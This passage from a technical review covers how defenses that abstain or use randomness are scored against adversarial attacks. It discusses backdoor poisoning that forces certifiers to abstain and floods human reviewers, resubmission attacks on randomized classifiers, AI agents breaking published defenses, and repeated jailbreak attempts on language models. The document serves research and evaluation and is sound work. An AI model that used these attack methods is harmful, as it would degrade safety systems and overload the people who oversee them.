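A perfect detector of attacks rejects every altered picture, so an attacker who wants rejections always succeeds against it. Addepalli and colleagues therefore report the share of test pictures that at least one of their attacks causes the system to reject. This share was 100% for CCAT on CIFAR-10 and 44% for a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the weights as well as the pictures during training. The attacks were built to cause wrong labels, so an attack designed to force rejections could probably exceed 44%.

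An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that stays inactive until the attacker adds a trigger to the input. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies this attack on systems that run a certifier on every input. The certifier tries to prove that no alteration within ε would change the label. If it fails, the system abstains and uses a fallback, such as a slower program or a person.

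In the MNIST experiments, the trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel white square in one corner. The attacker added a few digits to the training data, each with this square and a random label. The network couldn't learn a stable answer for such pictures, so its confidence on them was low and the certifier couldn't prove that the label was safe. The network behaved almost normally on pictures without the square, so a routine test wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

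With an ordinary training method and ε = 0.02, the certifier succeeded on 88.3% of the pictures with the square before poisoning. This fell to 8.9% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, and to 3.5% at 1%. Another table in the paper lists 15.6% for what appears to be the same experiment at 1%, so the exact figure may vary between runs. According to the abstract, 1% poisoning can cut certified robustness by 95 points, but that figure comes from a stronger attack in which the attacker controls the whole training process.

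That stronger attack is the clearest case of making a system abstain without making it misclassify. The networks still labelled 98.6% of the triggered digits correctly on average, but at ε = 0.05 the certifier couldn't certify any of them, so the system abstained every time. A score that counted only wrong labels would show almost no damage.

After poisoning, the certifier still approved 93.6% of triggered digits at ε = 0.05 when the victim used a training method designed for certification, but accuracy on triggered digits, averaged over the five networks trained for different budgets, was only 8.8%. The certifier proves that a label is stable, but a stable label can still be wrong, so this system would usually have given a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

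The attack also worked on German traffic signs. With the most robust of the three training methods and ε = 0.01, the share of triggered signs that the certifier approved fell from 73% to 32%. In a car, each failure would hand control to the driver. Lorenz and colleagues also describe an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. They write the average cost of an answer as

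average cost = cost of the model + (abstention rate × cost of the fallback)

Suppose the store receives 10,000 apps a day and its reviewers can check 500. If the scanner abstains on 2% of apps, they have 200 to check. If an attacker puts the trigger in a software library used by 2,000 of the apps, and the scanner abstains on 95% of those 2,000, the reviewers have about 2,060 apps to check, about four times as many as they can handle. The store must then delay harmless updates or publish apps without checking them.

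Lorenz and colleagues tried three defenses designed for ordinary backdoors. Removing inactive neurons raised the certified share of triggered digits from 15.6% to 38.0% at best. The other two detected nothing, because they look for a trigger that pushes pictures towards one label. These attacks aren't limited by ε and need access to the training data or process, so their success rates aren't comparable with the robust accuracies above.

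### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

The scores so far measure alterations to a genuine picture. An attacker may instead send something that isn't close to any genuine input, so there is no perturbation size on which to base a penalty. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) consider this case in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their learner receives labelled training examples drawn from a distribution P and unlabelled test examples that an adversary may choose freely. It then returns a classifier that abstains on some inputs.

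They guarantee a low error rate on the test examples and a low rejection rate on examples from P. Both guarantees are necessary because a classifier could achieve the first by rejecting everything and the second by never rejecting. Edelman and Goel use a similar asymmetry in their rule for streams, described at the start.

An example shows why the learner must be able to abstain. Suppose a machine works only within some unknown range of temperatures, and it worked in every training example, all of which lie between 10 and 30 degrees. The range might end at 31 degrees or at 90. The learner can't reliably answer an adversary who asks about 60 degrees, however many examples it has seen between 10 and 30. Abstaining does no harm to ordinary users, who never ask about 60 degrees.

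The guarantee applies when the correct labels come from a class of functions with bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For ranges on a line it is two, because a range can contain both, either or neither of two points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Goldwasser and colleagues also give guarantees for some other settings, including one in which no function in the class fits the labels perfectly.

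Their guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the classifier and has unlimited computing power. But it doesn't ensure an answer for inputs the adversary chose, so the classifier may reject every altered road sign, provided it accepts nearly all the genuine ones. The guarantee also limits only the rate of errors, so a 1% rate on 10,000 test examples still allows 100 wrong labels, and the adversary may need only one.

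### Random votes that abstain

Randomized smoothing combines abstention with random answers, which makes it especially hard to score. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed a widely used version in 2019. According to Addepalli and colleagues, the system applies a statistical test to the two labels that get the most votes from noisy copies of the input, and abstains if the test doesn't show clearly enough which label is ahead.

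Suppose the system uses 100 noisy copies, only two labels appear, and the test allows a failure probability of 0.1%. A two-sided test requires the leading label to win at least 67 of the 100 votes. If the network outputs "cat" on 60% of noisy copies, "cat" reaches 67 votes only about 9% of the time, and otherwise the system almost always abstains. With 1,000 copies, the required share falls to about 55%, and the system returns "cat" about 99.9% of the time. An abstention may therefore mean only that the system used too few copies, and the next run on the same picture may produce an answer.

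The failure probability is an upper limit on the chance that one run returns a label other than the one the network would give most often over unlimited draws. It doesn't limit how often the classifier abstains or how often its label is wrong, since the network's most frequent answer may itself be wrong. The limit applies to each run separately. At 0.1%, it allows an average of up to ten mismatches with the most frequent label over 10,000 test pictures. If an attacker resubmits one picture 1,000 times with fresh noise, the chance of at least one mismatch can reach 63%.

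Certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of test pictures that get the right label with a guarantee covering that distance. An abstention provides neither, so it lowers certified accuracy as much as a wrong label does. Suppose two systems each certify the right label for 600 of 1,000 pictures. The first abstains on the remaining 400, and the second mislabels them. Both have a certified accuracy of 60%, although the first would be far better as a content filter.

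Certified accuracy counts abstentions on the clean picture as failures, but it doesn't measure those that an attacker could cause within the certified distance. The guarantee covers only which label is most frequent, so an alteration within that distance may still shrink the label's lead. If it reduces the true label's share of votes from 90% to 55%, the guarantee still holds, but a system that takes 100 draws will abstain about 99% of the time. The attack has then succeeded if its goal was to leave a driver without an answer, though not if its goal was to cause a wrong label.

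### Voting on noisy features

Addepalli and colleagues add the noise to the features, the numbers that the network computes before it chooses a label, rather than to the picture. The main part of the network processes the picture once. The system then draws 100 noisy versions of the features, and a small final network labels each of them. This adds only about 2% to the computing time. If the most frequent label has enough votes, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system rejects the picture.

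They set the threshold so that the system rejects at most 10% of the clean pictures it would have labelled correctly. They chose it on the test set itself, both for their own method and its competitors. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against six attacks. The third row is what remains after the first two.

| Result across the attacks | AWP with a confidence threshold | Feature smoothing with a vote |
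|---|---|---|
| Always accepted and right | 44.1% | 43.2% |
| Accepted and wrong at least once | 39.1% | 33.7% |
| Rejected at least once, never accepted and wrong | 16.9% | 23.2% |
| Reported accuracy on accepted pictures | 53.0% | 56.2% |

The reported accuracy is the first row divided by the sum of the first two, so it leaves out the third row. Feature smoothing scores 3 points higher on this measure, even though it gives the right answer under every attack slightly less often.

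Which system is better for a given use depends on c, the fixed penalty for a rejection defined earlier. Each system's loss is its value in the second row plus c times its value in the third. Feature smoothing has the lower loss if a rejection is less than about 86% as bad as a wrong label (c < 0.86), and AWP has the lower loss above that. For a content filter, c would easily be below 0.86, but for a fast-moving car it might not be.

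The comparison also depends on the attacks. The same six attacks made CCAT accept a wrong label on only 8.5% of pictures. Chen and colleagues used attacks designed to find wrong labels with high confidence, and measured an error of 72.3% for CCAT at the same budget with no penalty for rejection. The two tests used different thresholds and may have used different networks, but such a large gap suggests that the six attacks were poorly suited to CCAT.

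Addepalli and colleagues also combined the two methods. If CCAT accepts a picture, the smoothing network labels it without an option to reject. If CCAT rejects it, the smoothing system takes a vote and may still accept it. This keeps the rejection rate for correctly labelled clean pictures at about 1%, because the combined system abstains only when a picture fails both checks. Slightly altered pictures that CCAT rejects may also still get a label.

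Random voting makes even the first row of the table uncertain. Suppose the threshold is 70 votes out of 100, and the network labels a picture correctly on 70% of noisy draws, whichever attack has altered it. The system then accepts the picture in about 55% of runs. If the evaluator runs the vote once for each of the six attacks, the picture has only about a 3% chance of counting as always accepted. Adding attacks or repeating votes would lower that chance further.

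## How benchmarks and guidelines score these defenses

Most researchers who propose a defense take their scoring rule from published advice, a standard test program or a leaderboard. The people who created these have already decided how to treat randomness and rejection, sometimes only by leaving them out.

### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which includes a checklist for avoiding mistakes that had spoiled earlier evaluations. They warn readers not to follow it mechanically, because a useless defense could pass every item.

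For randomized defenses, the guidelines recommend averaging over several draws at each step of an attack, and also running the attack with the randomness fixed at one value. An attack that fails with the randomness fixed is probably faulty, so its failure against fresh draws is not evidence that the defense works. Once the attack works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate falls. By this standard, Lucas and colleagues' test of DiffPure looks doubtful, because their attack left accuracy at 67% with the seed fixed.

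A paper should also state what the attacker knows about the random draws. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh noise as a legitimate secret if the attacker knows its distribution. In general, a secret must be easy for the defender to replace, and it should be impossible to extract by querying the system. A defense that always adds the same random vector to the network's output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

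The guidelines don't specify how many draws to take, or whether to score by average, by vote or over repeated attempts. They do make a general recommendation to count a picture as robust only if it withstands every attack the evaluator tried. For a deterministic classifier, this measures the worst case. With a randomized classifier, each attack also brings a new draw, so an evaluator who tries five attacks and tests each result once unintentionally measures an any-of-5 score. If a defense mislabels a picture 10% of the time whatever the attack, the picture survives all five tests only 59% of the time.

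For defenses that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues ask for clean accuracy and an ROC curve, and they give the attacker access to the whole system, including the detector. They set no limit on false positives. They also note that some applications can't reject images with a little harmless noise, which would rule out the CCAT network described earlier.

One of their sanity checks is that every attack should eventually succeed if the budget is unlimited. The check also applies to detectors, because the attacker can replace the input with a genuine picture of another class, as in the earlier MNIST example.

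### AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that evaluators wouldn't have to tune an attack for each defense. They also adapted it to randomized classifiers. In the adapted version, the two variants of PGD average 20 gradients at every step. Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients, keeps a change only if it improves the average loss over 20 runs. They left out the fourth attack, FAB, because it stops at or near the decision boundary, where another random draw may well restore the right label.

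They report the mean accuracy over five runs, which estimates the expected score on a single draw. This scoring rule therefore favors defenses that err occasionally on every image, even though such defenses would do badly against an attacker who can keep resubmitting. The rule does not treat rejection separately.

All nine of their results for randomized defenses were lower than the published figures, by 5.9 to 37.7 points. Seven were more than 10 points lower, compared with 13 of the 49 results for deterministic defenses. The nine results come from only three papers, so they are weak evidence that inventors overestimate randomized defenses more often. Six of them concern one family of energy-based models, in which randomness had so little influence that Croce and Hein built the attacks without averaging. The drops in those six results are probably due more to weak original attacks than to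 randomness.

The way they combine attacks may also lower the defenses' scores a little. For each picture, they use the attack with the best average over the five runs. If the same runs also provide the score, lucky draws favor the attacker. For example, if two attacks each fool the classifier in half of all draws, the higher of their five-run averages will be about 62% on average. One defense's accuracy was 48.8% under the best single attack and 45.6% under the combination. Some of that difference may be luck, although different attacks also succeed on different pictures.

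The released program has a more serious problem, according to Liu, Liu and colleagues, the group that re-tested DiffPure. It judges from a single run whether an attack has worked, and it runs its attacks in sequence, passing on only the pictures that have survived so far. A single wrong answer given by chance can therefore remove a picture before a stronger attack has tried it. The group's modified version, *AutoAttackFix*, tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one the classifier gets right least often, which raises the success rate by up to 10 points.

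### RobustBench admits only deterministic classifiers

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) avoids these problems by requiring a "fully deterministic forward pass", so that the same picture always produces the same output. It also excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero or that run an optimization loop for each answer. The project's README lists the same three conditions.

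They object to randomized entries partly because noisy gradients make standard attacks less effective, and averaging over draws doesn't always solve this. They also note that the label can change between runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. They accept that randomness can improve robustness, and say they will lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test becomes available. They acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard until then.

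The three conditions don't mention detectors, but the scoring gives no credit for detecting an attack. An entry returns one score per class, and an image counts as robust only if the correct class has the highest score under every permitted alteration. A CIFAR-10 defense with an eleventh output for "rejected" would therefore lose credit for an image whenever it rejected an altered version of it.

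A purifier with all its noise fixed in advance would seem to meet the determinism rule, but it would score much lower than its inventors usually report, as Liu and Wei's tests with known noise showed.

### Should a leaderboard exclude randomized defenses?

Randomness can defeat a fixed set of attacks with little effort. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) built a toy defense to show how uninteresting such a defense can be. It adds a little random noise to the image and returns only the winning class, without a confidence score. It completely stopped two of the three attacks in their warm-up test. A leaderboard that ran only fixed attacks would attract many entries like this.

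A leaderboard with one column for robust accuracy also has to choose one criterion. DiffPure's worst-of-10 score was little more than half its average under the same attack, so its rank would depend heavily on that choice. Lucas and colleagues consider randomness often unnecessary for robustness, and on that view leaving randomized defenses off the leaderboard would lose little. The earlier evidence on purification makes that less convincing.

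However, Croce and Hein, who both worked on RobustBench, had already concluded in their AutoAttack paper that their method was suitable for randomized defenses. Deterministic defenses can also get unreliable scores. One deterministic network on the leaderboard scored 18.5% under AutoAttack, but only 7.4% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times. They kept that entry and marked it as potentially unreliable, and they could do the same with randomized entries.

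The objection about definitions is also weak for a randomized ensemble of a few networks, because an evaluator can calculate the ensemble's error probability exactly. Dbouk and Shanbhag's BARRE ensembles gained about five points over a single network under the same attack, yet the rule keeps them off the list. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that strong and practical randomized defenses remain elusive, so the rule has probably excluded few excellent defenses so far. But adversarial training's place at the top of the list doesn't show that it is better than the defenses that were ineligible.

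A separate list for randomized defenses that shows the average and the any-of-10 score side by side would meet most of these objections. The main obstacle is time, since a careful test of one purifier on 510 images can take nine days.

### A contest where one mistake is enough

Brown and colleagues also proposed a contest with a much harsher rule. A defense must label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers get its code and weights and may submit any picture, with no perturbation budget. The defense is broken if it gives one label to a picture that all the human judges agree shows the other. Abstaining on an attacker's picture never counts against it.

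To prevent defenses from abstaining on everything, the organizers planned to test them on a private set of clean pictures. The paper words the threshold in three ways: 80% accuracy, abstention on at most 20% of the pictures, and perfect accuracy on 80% of them. Under the strictest reading, a defense must label at least 80% of the clean pictures correctly and abstain on the rest. This is generous compared with the 1% false positive rate at which Carlini and Wagner wanted detectors tested.

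The rule therefore favors extremely cautious detectors. It also means that a system that fails on one picture in 10,000 loses the contest as soon as an attacker finds that picture. Robust error with detection averages over pictures, so the same system would have an error of only 0.01%.

Randomized defenses have little chance of winning under this rule. Each team could submit ten pictures a day, and a defense had to survive for 90 days to win, so one team would have 900 attempts. Suppose a defense has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mislabeling a certain picture each time it runs, and the organizers run it once per submission. A team that used all its attempts on this picture would have a 59% chance of breaking the defense, and five teams doing the same would together have a 99% chance. The paper doesn't specify how often the organizers would run a randomized defense on each picture.

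When Brown and colleagues wrote the paper, they were inviting entries only to a warm-up round with fixed attacks. The contest itself was to start once researchers could conclusively beat those attacks. The paper therefore reports no winner and no broken entries, and the later RobustBench paper cites the challenge only for its warm-up. Neither paper contains evidence that a defense could last 90 days.

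### AutoAdvExBench

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code, can break published defenses. The agent receives a defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

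Carlini, Rando and colleagues count a defense as broken if its robust accuracy is less than half its clean accuracy. A defense whose accuracy falls from 90% to 46% under attack is unbroken by this rule, while one that falls from 50% to 24% is broken. They prefer to show the robust accuracy of every defense in a sorted curve, and offer the count of broken defenses for readers who need a single number. They put no limit on failed attempts, running time or computation, but ask researchers to report all three.

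In the preprint of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent broke 21% of the real implementations. In the version published at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, several agents together broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. These figures are for models from 2025 and depend on a rule that is vague about both randomness and rejection.

The collection includes randomized and rejecting defenses, but the preprint gives no separate scoring rule for either. It describes the score as accuracy on the altered pictures. Taken literally, this counts every rejection as an error, so an agent could "break" a detector with clumsy alterations that the detector correctly flags. One detector, BAARD, fell from 94.1% to 0% under several agents. BAARD may have flagged some or all of those pictures if rejections count as errors, but if they count in the defense's favor, every picture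 got through with a wrong label.

The number of draws is also missing. A purifier by Yoon and colleagues had 85.3% accuracy on clean pictures and 86.8% after one agent's attack. With 1,000 pictures and one draw for each, fresh noise alone could produce such a rise. Randomness also protected some defenses for a reason unrelated to robustness. The agent first had to rewrite the defense in a form it could attack, and it sometimes failed to recognize a correct rewrite because the random outputs didn't exactly match the original's.

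### The rules side by side

| Evaluator | Draws | Rejection of an attacked picture | Limit on clean rejections | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 guidelines | Several per attack step, no number given | Shown in an ROC curve | None | No limit on the search |
| AutoAttack, randomized version | 20 per attack step, 5 for the score | No rule | None | A fixed set of attacks |
| RobustBench | One is enough, since entries are deterministic | No such output | None | AutoAttack, plus any outside attack that lowers the score |
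| Bird-or-bicycle contest | Not stated | Never an error | 20% | 10 a day per team, for 90 days |
| AutoAdvExBench | Not stated | Not stated, apparently an error | None | Unlimited |

Two hypothetical defenses show how much results can differ under these rules. The first never rejects, labels every clean picture correctly, and mislabels the attacker's best version of each picture in 5% of random draws. It scores 95% under Croce and Hein's rule, and AutoAdvExBench would list it as unbroken. It wouldn't qualify for RobustBench. In the contest, a single team would have a 97% chance of breaking it within a week.

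The second defense is deterministic. It rejects every altered picture and 15% of clean ones, and labels the remaining clean ones correctly. Nobody could break it in the contest, but its robust accuracy would be 0% under RobustBench's definition.

### The same choice for language models

A language model that refuses a forbidden request once may comply on another try, so its developer also has to decide how many attempts to allow. Reporting success within one, ten and 100 attempts is much more informative than reporting only one of them. As with images, a 5% success rate on single attempts could mean anything from 5% within 100 independent attempts, if the attack always works on the same few requests, to over 99%, if it is equally likely to work on every request.

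For the same reason, the mismatched comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined can't show which of its two methods is stronger. The method that looked weaker succeeded on 31% of requests with one response each, while the other succeeded on 89% within 392 responses. If all requests were equally vulnerable, the first method would succeed on about 98% within ten responses. But if it always worked on the same 31% of requests, more responses wouldn't raise its success rate.

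A refusal or a filter that blocks the answer works like a classifier's rejection, so an attack success rate means little without the share of ordinary requests that the model also refuses. Penalties for blocked attempts also affect how the rate should be read. If the developer closes an account after three blocked attempts, the success rate within 100 attempts describes an attacker with dozens of accounts.
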